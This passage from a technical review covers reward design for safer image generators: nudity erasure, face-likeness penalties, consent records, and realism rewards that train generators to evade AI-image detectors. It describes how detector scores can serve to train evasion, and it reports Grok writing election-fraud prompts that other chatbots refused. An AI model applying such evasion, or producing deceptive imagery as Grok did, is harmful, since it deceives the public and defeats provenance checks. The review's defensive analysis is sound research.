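Rescaling this to the range from 0 to 1 gives 1 − p_porn for any positive α and negative β. The two settings would then give the same reward, and the 15-point gap would be noise. If the classifier has more classes, the weights can affect the rescaled reward.

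The runs with a single score are more informative because Han and Li measured them every 10 epochs. With the safety score alone, the CLIP score fell from 31.05 at epoch 10 to 29.84 at epoch 50. The value of 21.16 for epoch 40 is probably a misprint, since the values for epochs 30 and 50 are 30.26 and 29.84. With the alignment score alone, the CLIP score stayed close to 31 throughout. The alignment score therefore seems to help the generator keep following harmless prompts.

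The model reached 93.89% with the alignment score alone, only about two points below its result with the safety score alone. This seems to contradict Han and Li's claim that the model "struggles to erase" nudity with only the alignment score. The target caption described a clothed person, which probably explains much of the result.

They also acknowledge that fixed weights treat all unsafe prompts alike, so the reward may suppress too much on a mildly suggestive prompt and too little on a highly explicit one.

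### Editing uploaded pictures

Image editing matters most for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) because abusers often start from a victim's photograph. Stable Diffusion can edit an uploaded picture by adding some noise and then removing it while following a prompt. Safety training that works on text prompts may fail here because the uploaded picture can already contain nudity.

To test this, Han and Li made 800 nude pictures with the original model and fed each one back with the prompt "a photo of a naked person". After ForceForget, 96.4% of the edited pictures were free of nudity, compared with 8.4% to 28.6% for five earlier concept erasure methods. In a similar test in 2024, ShieldDiff had the best average nudity score, 1.29, against 1.46 and 1.56 for two rivals. A score above 1 still means that a good deal of nudity remained.

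A second test started from a picture without nudity, which is closer to what nudifier services do. All of ForceForget's edits were clean, compared with 59.2% to 93.8% for the earlier methods. But all 500 edits started from the same generated picture, so the evidence is narrow. Neither test used photographs of real people or varied the prompt. Both used a fixed edit strength of 0.5, and a different strength would preserve more or less of the starting picture.

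### One score at the end or one at every step

ShieldDiff and ForceForget both score only the finished picture. This terminal reward gives training little information about which denoising steps caused a problem. Flow-GRPO works the same way. It applies one advantage to every step that led to a picture, as the GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues explains.

Suppose a generator takes four steps, and a judge estimates after each one how unsafe the final picture will be, giving 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. The third step made the picture unsafe, but a terminal reward makes all four steps less likely to the same degree. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) objects that this overstates the influence of some steps and understates the influence of others. With enough pictures the errors average out, but training takes longer and is less stable.

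*DenseGRPO* (2026) replaces the single score with one for each step. From each half-finished state, the program predicts the picture that would result if generation simply ran to the end, and the judge scores that prediction. The reward for a step is then the gain it brought:

ΔRₜ = R(predicted picture after the step) − R(predicted picture before it).

In the example, with R as 1 minus the unsafe score, the third step gets −0.6 and the others get roughly zero. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) uses the same idea. However, the judge has to run many times per picture, including on early predictions that may be too blurred to score reliably.

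A middle way keeps the terminal reward and adds a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from a noisy intermediate state. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, applied it to nudity. Their reward is 1 minus the probability of unsafe content according to a public detector, and the advantage at step t is

Aₜ = r(x₀, c) − V(xₜ, c, t),

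where V is the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.3 and the finished picture earns 0.9, the advantage is 0.6. If the critic already predicted 0.9, it is zero, because the outcome was no surprise by then. This brings back the kind of network that GRPO had done away with, but here it supplies a separate baseline for every step.

On I2P, Vysotskyi and colleagues counted 40 NudeNet detections after training, against 743 for the original Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their total is not comparable with ForceForget's 38 or with Kumar and colleagues' total, because the three papers start from different counts for the same original model.

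It is also unclear how much the critic contributed. Vysotskyi and colleagues found that their method learned faster than DDPO and reached higher rewards, but the reward in that comparison was an aesthetic score, not a safety score. ForceForget removed most detectable nudity without a critic, so terminal rewards are evidently enough for that, though better credit for individual steps may make safety training more efficient or steadier.

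### Steering a generator without changing it

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) instead uses step-by-step rewards to train a policy network of about 0.8 million weights, which decides how strongly to intervene while the generator removes noise. The generator's own weights stay unchanged. This Han is Eungyeol Han of Yonsei University, not the Dong Han of ShieldDiff and ForceForget.

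For a picture that takes 50 steps, the policy acts every five steps. The program first estimates the finished picture from the current noisy state, and a second small network, the safety probe, estimates how unsafe that picture will be. The policy receives this score along with summary statistics of the current state, and chooses a strength a between 0 and 1. The program then changes the generator's noise estimate ε to

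ε − κ·a·d,

where κ is a fixed scale of 3 and d is the unsafe direction. To find d, the program compares the generator's noise estimates for the user's prompt, for an empty prompt and for a prompt that names an unsafe concept. It keeps only the elements in which the user's prompt and the unsafe prompt pull the same way, and never removes more than the user's prompt contributed. A harmless prompt should therefore leave little to remove.

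#### The safety probe

The probe is needed because the real judge is slow. That judge combines two detectors,

s = 0.4·s_NudeNet + 0.6·s_moderation,

where the second score comes from OpenAI's moderation service. Running both at every control step would mean decoding a full picture and calling an outside service each time. Han and Lee instead recorded 5,000 runs of the unmodified generator, scored the intermediate pictures with the real judge, and trained the probe to reproduce the scores directly from the generator's compressed internal data. Training a small model to imitate a larger system in this way is called distillation.

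The probe missed 4% of the cases that the real judge flagged, and 6% once the policy had begun to change the pictures. The probe can be no better than the detectors behind it, so it is likely to miss an unsafe concept that both detectors miss.

#### The two rewards

At each control step, the policy earns

rₜ = λₛ(t)·(score before − score after) − 0.1·C(a) − 0.05·D.

The first part rewards a fall in the probe's unsafe score. C(a) = 0.01·a² is a penalty for intervening, and D is the squared distance between the new state and the state the generator would have reached without intervention. With these settings, the penalty for intervening at full strength is only 0.001, so it should discourage little except interventions that achieve nothing.

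The weight λₛ(t) grows from 0.1 at the start to 1.0 at the end because early estimates of the picture are unreliable. If the weight were constant, the safety rewards across all steps would add up to the first score minus the last. With a growing weight, the same reduction in score is rewarded up to ten times as much late as early. This gives the policy some incentive to delay reductions, which is a risk if content becomes harder to change as the picture forms.

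At the end, the policy also earns

r_final = aesthetic score − unsafe score + 0.5·CLIP score,

with the real judge supplying the unsafe score for the finished picture. The CLIP term uses the user's original prompt, so the conflict from ShieldDiff returns for explicit requests.

#### Results

Han and Lee tested the policy on seven kinds of unsafe prompt from I2P, including violence and self-harm. A picture counted as inappropriate if its combined score exceeded 0.5. The table gives the share of inappropriate pictures for the 100 sexual prompts alone. SAFREE, a rival method that needs no training, filters unsafe concepts out of the prompt's embedding and the picture's internal features. The adversarial prompts are versions that attack programs rewrote to get past safeguards.

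| Generator | Prompts | Original | SAFREE | Steering policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Ordinary | 44% | 21% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Adversarial | 44% | 13% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | Ordinary | 42% | 20% | 18% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | Adversarial | 43% | 12% | 11% |
| Stable Diffusion v3.0 | Ordinary | 45% | 22% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion v3.0 | Adversarial | 46% | 14% | 13% |

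The policy cuts the share of inappropriate pictures by more than half for all three generators. Its lead over SAFREE is one or two pictures in a hundred, which is small for a method that needs training, although Han and Lee report a statistically significant difference in the average scores across all categories. Oddly, both methods did better on the adversarial prompts than on the ordinary ones, which suggests that the rewriting weakened some of the requests.

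About one sexual prompt in five still led to an inappropriate picture, so the policy could not be the only safeguard. With the policy, the worst picture in a batch of 25 from Stable Diffusion v1.5 had an average unsafe score of 0.68 across all categories, compared with 0.95 for the original model. FID for that generator rose from 14.43 to 15.76, a smaller loss of image quality than in the other two designs, perhaps partly because the policy can leave harmless pictures alone.

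Han and Lee also removed each reward in turn. Without the step-by-step rewards, 31% of pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.5 were inappropriate, compared with 19% for the full method. Their main comparison gives 21% for the full method, and this discrepancy is as large as the method's lead over SAFREE. Without the final reward, the share of inappropriate pictures was only slightly higher, at 22%, but FID rose to 18.43.

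The paper concludes that step-by-step feedback is critical, but its test does not quite isolate the effect of that feedback. The step rewards also carry much of the total weight on safety, so removing them makes aesthetics and matching the prompt count for more. A fairer test would move the same amount of safety reward to the end and check whether the result still got worse.

Because the policy is separate from the generator, anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the policy out, just as they can remove a filter. ForceForget's added LoRA weights can also be left out if a developer distributes them as a separate file, but the developer can instead merge them into the model before release. The separation can be useful for a hosted service, which could apply the policy by default and switch it off when a consent record permits a particular picture, without maintaining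 a second generator.

### Identity and consent

None of the three designs includes a score for who is in the picture or whether that person agreed to it, so all three are close to the nudity-only rule.

The CLIP terms can reward sexualised pictures of real people. Han and colleagues illustrate ShieldDiff with prompts that include a "boudoir photoshoot" of Elon Musk. A picture of Musk in underwear in a bedroom would contain none of the five unsafe classes, and its CLIP score would rise the more it looked like him, so the reward would favour a sexualised picture of a recognisable person over one of nobody in particular. ForceForget does not reward a match with the name, but a picture of someone in a bikini may well satisfy its target caption about a person wearing clothes.

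Neither ForceForget's judge nor the rewards for the steering policy can detect whether an edit undressed the person in an uploaded photograph, because the judge scores only the finished picture and the rewards include no comparison with the original. To turn any of these designs into the combined rule, a developer would also have to add an estimate of whether a real person is recognisable. Step-by-step rewards would make that estimate harder, since the judge would have to recognise a face in a picture that is still partly noise.

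## Scoring the use of a real person's likeness

A judge can use face recognition to tell whether a generated picture shows a particular person. A recognition network turns a face into a list of numbers, called a face vector. Developers train the network so that photographs of one person give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, while photographs of different people do not. ArcFace, a widely used network, produces 512 numbers per face. The usual measure of resemblance is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated faces.

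### A penalty for resemblance

Let f(x₀) be the vector of the face in the generated picture, v₁ to v_N the vectors of the people to protect, and τ a threshold below which resemblance costs nothing. The likeness penalty is

L(x₀) = max(0, maxⱼ cos(f(x₀), vⱼ) − τ).

The penalty depends only on the closest match. With τ = 0.4, a similarity of 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.27, and a similarity of 0.3 gives none. For an edit, the judge can instead compare the result with the face in the uploaded picture, so N = 1. The judge applies the combined rule for NCII by multiplying L by a sexual-content score S between 0 and 1. The formula can't detect a likeness in a picture without a visible face, because there is no face vector to compare, even if a name in the prompt or a tattoo identifies the person.

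The threshold is hard to set. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) reports the average ArcFace similarity between real people and the pictures that seven personalisation tools made of them. The averages range from 0.30 to 0.67, and three are below 0.4, so a threshold of 0.4 would miss a typical picture from those three tools. A much lower threshold would start to penalise pictures of strangers who look a little like the real person.

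The judge also needs a reasonably clear picture. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *UMO* that face similarity fluctuates widely in the early denoising steps and settles after about step 5 in one generator and step 10 in another. They applied their face reward only in the last 10 of 25 steps for the first generator and the last 20 of 50 for the second. Images are therefore too noisy for scoring faces at the start, but faces can be scored during much of the process.

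### False matches

Suppose the recognition network wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. This rate is an assumption, but it sounds reassuringly low. If the protected set holds 10,000 faces, the judge compares every harmless face with all of them, and the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%,

provided the errors are independent. With 1,000 protected faces the chance is about 1%, and with 100,000 it is about 63%. To keep it at 0.1% for 10,000 faces, the network could make only one error in 10 million comparisons. A higher threshold would reduce the errors, but it would also let through more pictures that really do show a protected person.

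If 1 in 1,000 training pictures shows a protected person, then 100,000 pictures would include 100 real cases and trigger about 9,500 false alarms, so only about 1% of the penalties would be deserved.

GRPO can make this worse because it rescales score differences within each group. In a group of eight pictures of harmless faces, the chance that at least one falsely matches a protected face is about 55%. If exactly one does and the eight otherwise score the same, that picture's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, however small the penalty was. Some of this noise averages out over many prompts, but a face that happens to lie close to several protected ones would still be penalized repeatedly.

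Multiplying by the sexual score means that a false match affects only sexual pictures. The judge will still occasionally penalise a nude of a fictional adult by mistake. Making fewer comparisons also reduces false matches. If the prompt names someone, the judge can check that person's vector alone, and for an edit it can check only the uploaded face. The chance of a false match then returns to 1 in 100,000.

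### Rewards that pay for resemblance

Developers already put face similarity into rewards, but usually to increase it. Cheng and colleagues, who work at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tuned generators that place people from reference photographs in new scenes. For one person, their reward is simply the cosine between the generated face and the reference face. For several people, the program first pairs generated faces with references so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With N generated faces and M references, the reward is

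R = (1/MN)·Σⱼₖ wⱼₖ·cos(face j, reference k),

where wⱼₖ is 1 for a matched pair and −1 for every other combination. If the references are Anna and Ben, the generated Anna gains from looking like Anna and loses from looking like Ben. The negative weight is a small likeness penalty, although its purpose is to stop the generator from mixing people up.

The reward raised the identity score of the generator OmniGen2 from 62.41 to 91.57 on pictures of a single subject. On pictures with several subjects, ordinary training on the same data raised the score of another generator, UNO, only from 31.82 to 33.94, while the reward raised it to 69.09. Face similarity is evidently a strong training signal, and penalising it might work as well, though Cheng and colleagues did not try to make the right person less recognisable. Unlike DDPO and GRPO, their method passes the reward's gradient straight back into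 the generator, which is possible because the face recognition model is itself a neural network.

*Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) also rewards similarity between the face in a photograph and the face in the video made from it. *Reinforcement-Guided Synthetic Data Generation for Privacy-Sensitive Identity Recognition* (2026) rewards images whose features lie close to the centre of the stored features for the same person.

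Most users who upload a selfie want to look like themselves, so these rewards serve a legitimate purpose. They can even work together with a likeness penalty. Take a reward for edits of similarity minus λ·S·L, with τ = 0.4 and a penalty weight λ of 3, and suppose a user asks for a clothed person to be undressed:

| Edited picture | Similarity | Sexual score S | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed, same face | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
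| Nude, same face | 0.7 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Nude, different face | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Clothed, different face | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The clothed picture with the original face scores highest, and the non-consensual nude with the same face scores lowest. Without the penalty, these two would tie. The nude with a different face receives no penalty, even though the body or the room may still identify the victim. To prevent this, a developer also has to penalise the increase in sexualisation, regardless of the face.

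Tests of safety methods can also favour resemblance. To check that removing nudity had not damaged ForceForget's ability to draw people, Han and Li generated 2,750 pictures of 110 celebrities and ran them through GIPHY's celebrity detector. They found that 90.7% were recognisable, the second-best result among the methods they compared, and count this as retained usefulness. They fault two rival methods, MACE and Co-Erasing, for no longer producing the desired celebrity.

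This is a reasonable test of side effects, because nudity removal often spoils pictures of people. But for a developer who also wants to prevent fake endorsements, 90.7% measures how much of the problem remains. Pictures of fictional people, or of real people who have agreed to take part, would show the side effects without rewarding the model for copying people who haven't agreed.

### Removing one person from a generator

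Research on making a generator forget a particular face mostly does without rewards. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, work with generators that take a photograph of a person and a prompt. They retrain only the image encoder, the part that turns the photograph into numbers for the generator:

1. A face-swap program puts someone else's face into the photograph and leaves the rest as it was.
2. The encoder processes both versions, and the method marks the 40% of its output numbers that differ most as related to identity.
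3. Training shifts those numbers for the person to be removed, while keeping the encoder's output for other people close to what it was.

The training minimises distances between encoder outputs, so it uses neither a reward nor preferences. It needs one photograph of the person. After training, the generated pictures had a similarity of 0.01 to that photograph and 0.15 to photographs of the same person not used in training. For other people, the similarity was 0.55. Fifty-four participants compared pictures from before and after training and judged them to show the same person in about 7% of cases. Removing five people at once raised that to 12.5% and took 12,000 training steps instead of 1,000. The marking in step 2 is important because a simpler version that shifted all the numbers reduced the similarity for everyone else to 0.01 in the five-person test.

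Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, redirect a face instead of just pushing it away. Their generator, Arc2Face, draws portraits directly from an ArcFace vector. They choose an "anchor", another person whose similarity to the target is about 0.2, and train the generator to respond to the target's vector with the noise estimate

ε(anchor) − η·(ε(target) − ε(anchor)).

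With η = 1, this goes to the anchor and then the same distance beyond it, away from the target. A second loss keeps the results for other people stable. The method is again ordinary fine-tuning, without a reward or preferences.

Across 50 people, each removed from a fresh copy of the generator, average similarity to the target fell from 0.78 to 0.31. That is still about what the weakest tool in *No Way To Steal My Face* achieved when trying to depict someone, although the comparison is rough because the test sets differ. An average also obscures individual pictures that remain recognisable, so *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) also measures the share of pictures above a similarity threshold.

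Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues pick the anchor from the other people in a dataset of celebrity photographs, so a request for one person can produce a face that resembles another real person who has not consented either. An invented face would be safer.

Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use preference pairs to make a generator unlearn a celebrity's likeness. They make each pair by editing a picture of the celebrity with a different prompt. The edited picture, which keeps the layout but removes the celebrity, is the preferred one. Training follows DPO, except that they replace the error in estimating noise with the difference between the finished pictures that the generator predicts from two neighbouring noise levels. The noise error is a poor guide to what their generators will produce,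 because these need only 2 to 8 steps and have learned to jump almost directly to the finished picture. Patel and colleagues call the new measure an implicit reward, but no judge scores new pictures during training.

They measured success with the same GIPHY detector as Han and Li, but aimed for a low score for the target. The table shows their results for Angelina Jolie alongside those of the other two methods. The percentages and similarities are different measures, so only the direction of change is comparable.

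| Method | Training signal | Removed person | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, one person | Encoder distances | Similarity 0.01 afterwards | Similarity 0.55 afterwards |
| Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues | Noise estimates | Similarity from 0.78 to 0.31 | Similarity from 0.75 to 0.72 |
| Patel and colleagues, DreamShaper V8 | Preference pairs | Recognised: 60.94% to 0% | Recognised: 67.97% to 55.08% |
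| Patel and colleagues, DreamShaper V7 | Preference pairs | Recognised: 79.69% to 18.75% | Recognised: 69.14% to 49.61% |

The new error measure clearly helps. On DreamShaper V8, standard DPO also removed Jolie's likeness completely, but the detector then recognised other celebrities in only 8.59% of pictures. The evidence that training on preferences works better than other training is weaker. On V7, the fine-tuning method FADE removed Jolie's likeness completely and left other celebrities recognisable in 43.36% of pictures, which is arguably a better result for someone who wants their likeness removed.

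All three papers remove one person at a time or, at most, five together. None of their results shows that 10,000 people could be removed from a generator that must still generate proper images of everyone else.

### Muse Image and consent by default

Meta's launch of its image generator Muse Image on 7 July 2026 shows why the way a company records consent matters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) says users could make a picture by mentioning a public Instagram account, whose content then served as a reference. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) reports that a username was enough to generate someone's face.

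Meta's Muse AI feature on Instagram included every public account by default. Meta did not notify people when someone used their photographs, TechSpot reported in *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you* (2026). People could opt out in the settings, but this did not delete pictures that users had already made. Users, the talent agency CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected, according to Lindsay's *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (2026). SAG-AFTRA had urged its members to change their settings, AsiaOne reported in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026). Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July and conceded that it had "missed the mark".

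The Instagram setting was a poor record of consent because it recorded agreement that most people had never given. One switch covered both reuse on Instagram and use with Meta's AI features, so nobody could allow one and refuse the other. The setting also applied to an account rather than to each person pictured, although people's accounts contain many photographs of their friends and children. A judge that treated this setting as consent would have approved pictures of nearly anyone with a public account, and better face recognition would not have prevented that.

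Meta was able to end the feature within three days by turning off access to the photographs. This was enough because the photographs served as references at the time of each request. Removing faces that the generator had learned in training would have been harder.

### Three ways to use consent

A developer could keep a fixed list of people whom the generator must never depict, and train the generator with the likeness penalty or one of the removal methods. The developer could instead require an opt-in record for each request that involves a real person, and refuse requests without one. A third option is to vary the reward with the record, so that the generator learns to behave differently depending on whether permission exists.

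| | Fixed list | Opt-in record | Reward that changes with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Only people on the list | Anyone in an uploaded photograph or named in a prompt | The same people as with an opt-in record |
| Whose face data the developer stores | People who refuse | People who agree | People who agree |
| Withdrawing consent after training | Requires more training | Takes effect at the next request | Takes effect at the next request |
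| Private people | Unprotected unless they sign up | Protected by default | Protected by default, if the training worked |
| Lookalikes | May be unable to get pictures of themselves | May stand in for someone who refused | May stand in for someone who refused |

#### Fixed lists

A list of protected faces suits celebrities, whose names and faces the generator may already have learned from its training data. It suits private people less well, because those who most want to be left alone must hand over their face data. Storing face vectors instead of photographs offers less protection than it seems to, because Arc2Face can generate images of a person from the vector alone, with an average similarity of 0.78. A leaked list would therefore help people make the pictures it was meant to prevent.

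Private people can also protect their own photographs with changes that are hard to see but disrupt a generator. The method in *No Way To Steal My Face* cut the average similarity across the seven tools from 0.47 to 0.21. Shi and colleagues object that this works only if every available photograph of the person is protected, which is unrealistic when old or secretly taken ones exist.

Someone who agrees and later changes their mind has to join the list after training. Patel and colleagues needed only about 15 minutes on one graphics card to remove a concept, so a single request may take little computing time. But a company that receives such requests every day would have to keep retraining, and copies of an open model that people have already downloaded would not change.

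#### Opt-in records

An opt-in record treats people as not consenting unless they sign up, so the developer stores nothing about those who don't. For each person who signs up, the developer stores a face vector and the permitted uses, then compares uploaded faces with that vector. People can withdraw by deleting their record. If an uploaded face matches no record, the system can discard its vector immediately after the check.

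Registration is the weak point. If an abuser can register a victim's photograph as their own, the record will show consent the victim never gave, so the service has to verify that the person signing up is the person in the picture. Like a post-hoc filter, the check also does nothing once someone runs the model without it.

#### A reward that takes consent as an input

Let k be 1 if a valid record covers the requested use and 0 otherwise, and let q be the rest of the reward, such as picture quality and prompt faithfulness. A reward for NCII could then be

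r = q − λ·(1 − k)·S·L,

where L compares the result with the uploaded face. The generator has to receive k as well, for instance as an extra input next to the prompt. Without it, if half the training requests had consent, the average penalty would simply be half as large for everyone. With k as an input, training can use the same photograph and prompt twice, once with permission and once without, and reward different results. Each GRPO group should contain only one value of k, so that the method compares pictures made under the same rule.

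In this design, the generator learns to follow the value of k and does not have to memorise who has agreed. The training photographs can therefore come from a small number of volunteers or show invented people, and the generator does not need retraining when someone's record changes. But it can still make the forbidden pictures. On a hosted service, the company's server can set k from the record, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can set k to 1 or load an add-on model of the person.

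Cheng and colleagues, Han and Li, Han and Lee, and Vysotskyi and colleagues all use rewards that don't take consent as an input, so it is unclear how reliably a generator would follow the consent input k. Even a small failure rate would matter, because training a generator to make intimate pictures with permission might also improve the ones it makes without permission.

Lookalikes remain a problem for any system based on faces. Suppose a woman who resembles a famous actress registers and allows nude pictures of herself. The results may be recognisable as the actress, who has refused, and no threshold can reliably separate two people whose vectors are nearly identical. The developer could also check each result against a list of people who have refused. With 10,000 people on that list and the error rate assumed above, this check would wrongly block about 9.5% of the people who had consented.

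## Scoring realism that could deceive

A reward that discourages deceptive realism has to give lower scores to pictures that viewers would mistake for records of real events. This conflicts with the interests of users, who like realistic pictures, and developers, who want to supply them. Since late 2025, researchers have also published rewards that directly give higher scores to realistic pictures.

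### Rewards for looking real

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, turned detectors of AI-generated pictures into the judge. A picture earns more the more strongly the detectors take it for a real photograph. The reward has three parts:

- Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model trained for detection, looks for visible flaws such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur. Its score is the probability it gives to the answer "real".
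- OmniAID, a specialist detector, picks up traces that people can't see, such as abnormal noise. Its score is 1 minus the probability that the picture is fake.
- Long-CLIP, a variant of CLIP, measures how well the picture matches the prompt, so that the generator does not give up content for realism.

Training standardises each score separately within the group of pictures and adds the three results to get the advantage. A detector with a narrow range of scores therefore counts as much as one with a wide range.

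The method has two stages. In the first, the generator stays fixed while a small language model learns to rewrite short prompts. It learned to add scenic detail, imperfections and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". In the second, GRPO tunes the generator, which is FLUX.1-dev, an open model from Black Forest Labs. The reinforcement learning took about 230 steps in total on eight high-end graphics cards.

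| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Effort score | GPT-5 score | Wins against real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.9 | 43.0 | 12.6% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 12.8 | 45.2 | 23.0% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 19.1% |
| Tuned with the detector reward | 31.7 | 92.8 | 43.4% |
| Detector reward and rewritten prompts | 38.4 | 96.7 | 50.2% |

Effort is another specialist detector. Ye and colleagues also prompted GPT-5, OpenAI's general model, to look for signs that a picture was generated. Both scores measure how real the pictures seemed, from 0 to 100. For the last column, GPT-5 saw a generated picture next to a real photograph of a similar scene and had to choose the more realistic one. A result of 50% means it had no overall preference. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are models of human preferences.

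Ye and colleagues kept Effort and GPT-5 out of the reward, so the gains do not come only from overfitting to the two detectors used in training. But GPT-5, rather than people, chose the winning images, and two of the table's three columns come from GPT-5. The table is good evidence that the images became harder for machines to detect, but weaker evidence that they would fool a person.

In Adv-GRPO, a method from Mao and colleagues, the judge keeps learning to give high scores to a set of reference pictures and low scores to the generator's latest output, while the generator learns to raise its own score. One version uses a small classifier on top of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, as the judge. Human evaluators preferred the pictures from this version to those of the original generator, Stable Diffusion 3, in 72.4% of comparisons of aesthetics.

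Mao and colleagues made their reference pictures with another generator, Qwen-Image, so their experiments do not reward resemblance to photographs. With real photographs as references, the same procedure would train a detector and a generator against each other, so the generator could not rely on a fixed weakness in the detector. Mao and colleagues also used references in distinct styles to move the generator towards those styles. A developer could similarly use illustrations as references to move it away from realism for prompts where a photographic result would be dangerous.

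### How far detectors can be trusted

Because GRPO needs only a number from the judge, any detector that returns a confidence score can be used to train an image generator to evade it, even if its owner keeps the detector's model secret. Returning only "real" or "fake" would slow this down but not stop it, since some pictures in a group may still pass while others fail.

Keeping a detector secret also gives limited protection, because evasion carried over to detectors that weren't used in training, though the effect differed greatly between the two tested. Effort's average score doubled but stayed well below 50, still on the "fake" side. GPT-5's ratings went from undecided to "real" for almost every image. A platform would have lost some of its protection if it relied on a specialist detector like Effort, and nearly all of it if it relied on a general chatbot like GPT-5.

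Retraining a detector on the new pictures may restore some of the lost accuracy. In *MIRAGE*, Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a detector, rewarding correct verdicts and well-judged confidence. It beat earlier detectors by 5% on their own test set, which imitates what circulates online and includes pictures with face swaps, background changes or retouching, produced by 64 automated pipelines.

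General models did poorly on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 67.3% accuracy, Qwen-VL-Max 67.1% and QvQ-Max 48.6%. Gemini reached 82.3% on pictures that people had collected online and labelled, and 77.5% on face swaps. It reached only 56.9% on pictures edited by instruction and 50.6% on pictures that a generator had partly filled in or extended. Edits matter most when someone alters a genuine news photograph, because most of the picture is still real.

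Accuracy also varies greatly between generators. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 500 real photographs and 50 pictures from each of ten generators. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Detector | Real photographs recognised | Generated pictures caught | Recraft V3 pictures caught | Imagen 4 pictures caught |
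|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 90.4% | 56% | 94% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 78.0% | 20% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% | 58.2% | 12% | 24% |

The averages make the detectors look better than they are because the ten generators include old ones such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose images all three detectors caught at least 98% of the time. The detectors and generators all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are out of date. The finding that detection rates differ between generators will probably hold up longer. A developer can't assume that a detector with a good published average works on the model being trained.

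Having detectors explain their verdicts does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues had each detector explain its verdict, then had people choose the better of two explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 94% of its comparisons, although it missed two in five generated pictures. GPT-4o, the most accurate detector, won only 33%. Readers evidently valued long, detailed explanations, even though a wrong verdict can come with one. Detectors commonly identified an anomaly but then dismissed it because the rest of the picture looked fine.

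Yang and colleagues also tested the models as judges of explanations. The best model agreed with the human choice 88.76% of the time. Two people agreed with each other 98.3% of the time when both had picked a clear winner, but only 68% of the time when ties and cases where both explanations were bad were included, so the task is less clear-cut than it seems from the 98.3% figure alone.

### What generators did before the 2026 midterms

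The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested six image generators in the spring of 2026 and again in October, shortly before the midterm elections. It asked them for fake evidence of familiar false claims, such as stuffed ballot boxes and mass voter fraud. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the team asked chatbots to write 100 prompts that would work in any image tool. Most of the chatbots refused, but xAI's Grok wrote the prompts, and the team ran them on the generators.

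According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), every tool produced convincing fakes in the spring. The fakes included a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that the October rerun found real safety improvements at only one of the six companies, OpenAI. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in response to election fraud prompts, but now it consistently produced cartoons. Two other companies had got worse. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. EconoTimes' *Brennan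 Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) adds that Gemini's pictures had become more realistic but still carried an invisible watermark, and that the other three companies had changed little.

These are results per company, not failure rates, and they cover one kind of request. OpenAI's improvement may be narrow. In the same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The two findings are compatible if the safeguard covers election fraud but not smears against candidates, or if the two groups tested different versions. Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) got election disinformation in 41% of 160 attempts with four generators. The prompts differ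 too much for these percentages to show a trend, but the problem clearly persists.

### A penalty on all realism

The simplest way to turn RealGen's idea round is to subtract realism from the reward:

r = q − λ·R(x₀),

where R is a realism score between 0 and 1 and q is the rest of the reward. The judge needs nothing but the picture. It does not have to know who is in it, what the user wants it for or whether an event took place.

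The penalty worsens results for everyone who wants a photographic look. Suppose a user asks for a photographic portrait of an invented person. A photographic version has q = 0.9 and R = 0.9, and a drawing has q = 0.7 and R = 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the photographic version earns 0.45 and the drawing 0.65, so the generator learns to produce a drawing instead. The same would happen with product pictures, film storyboards and interior designs, few of which could deceive anyone about a public event.

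A detector is also the wrong tool for scoring this penalty. The developer already knows that every picture being scored is generated and needs to measure whether a viewer would notice. A detector may rely on traces that no viewer can see, so the generator could avoid the penalty by adding invisible noise that the detector associates with fakes, while the picture looks as real as before.

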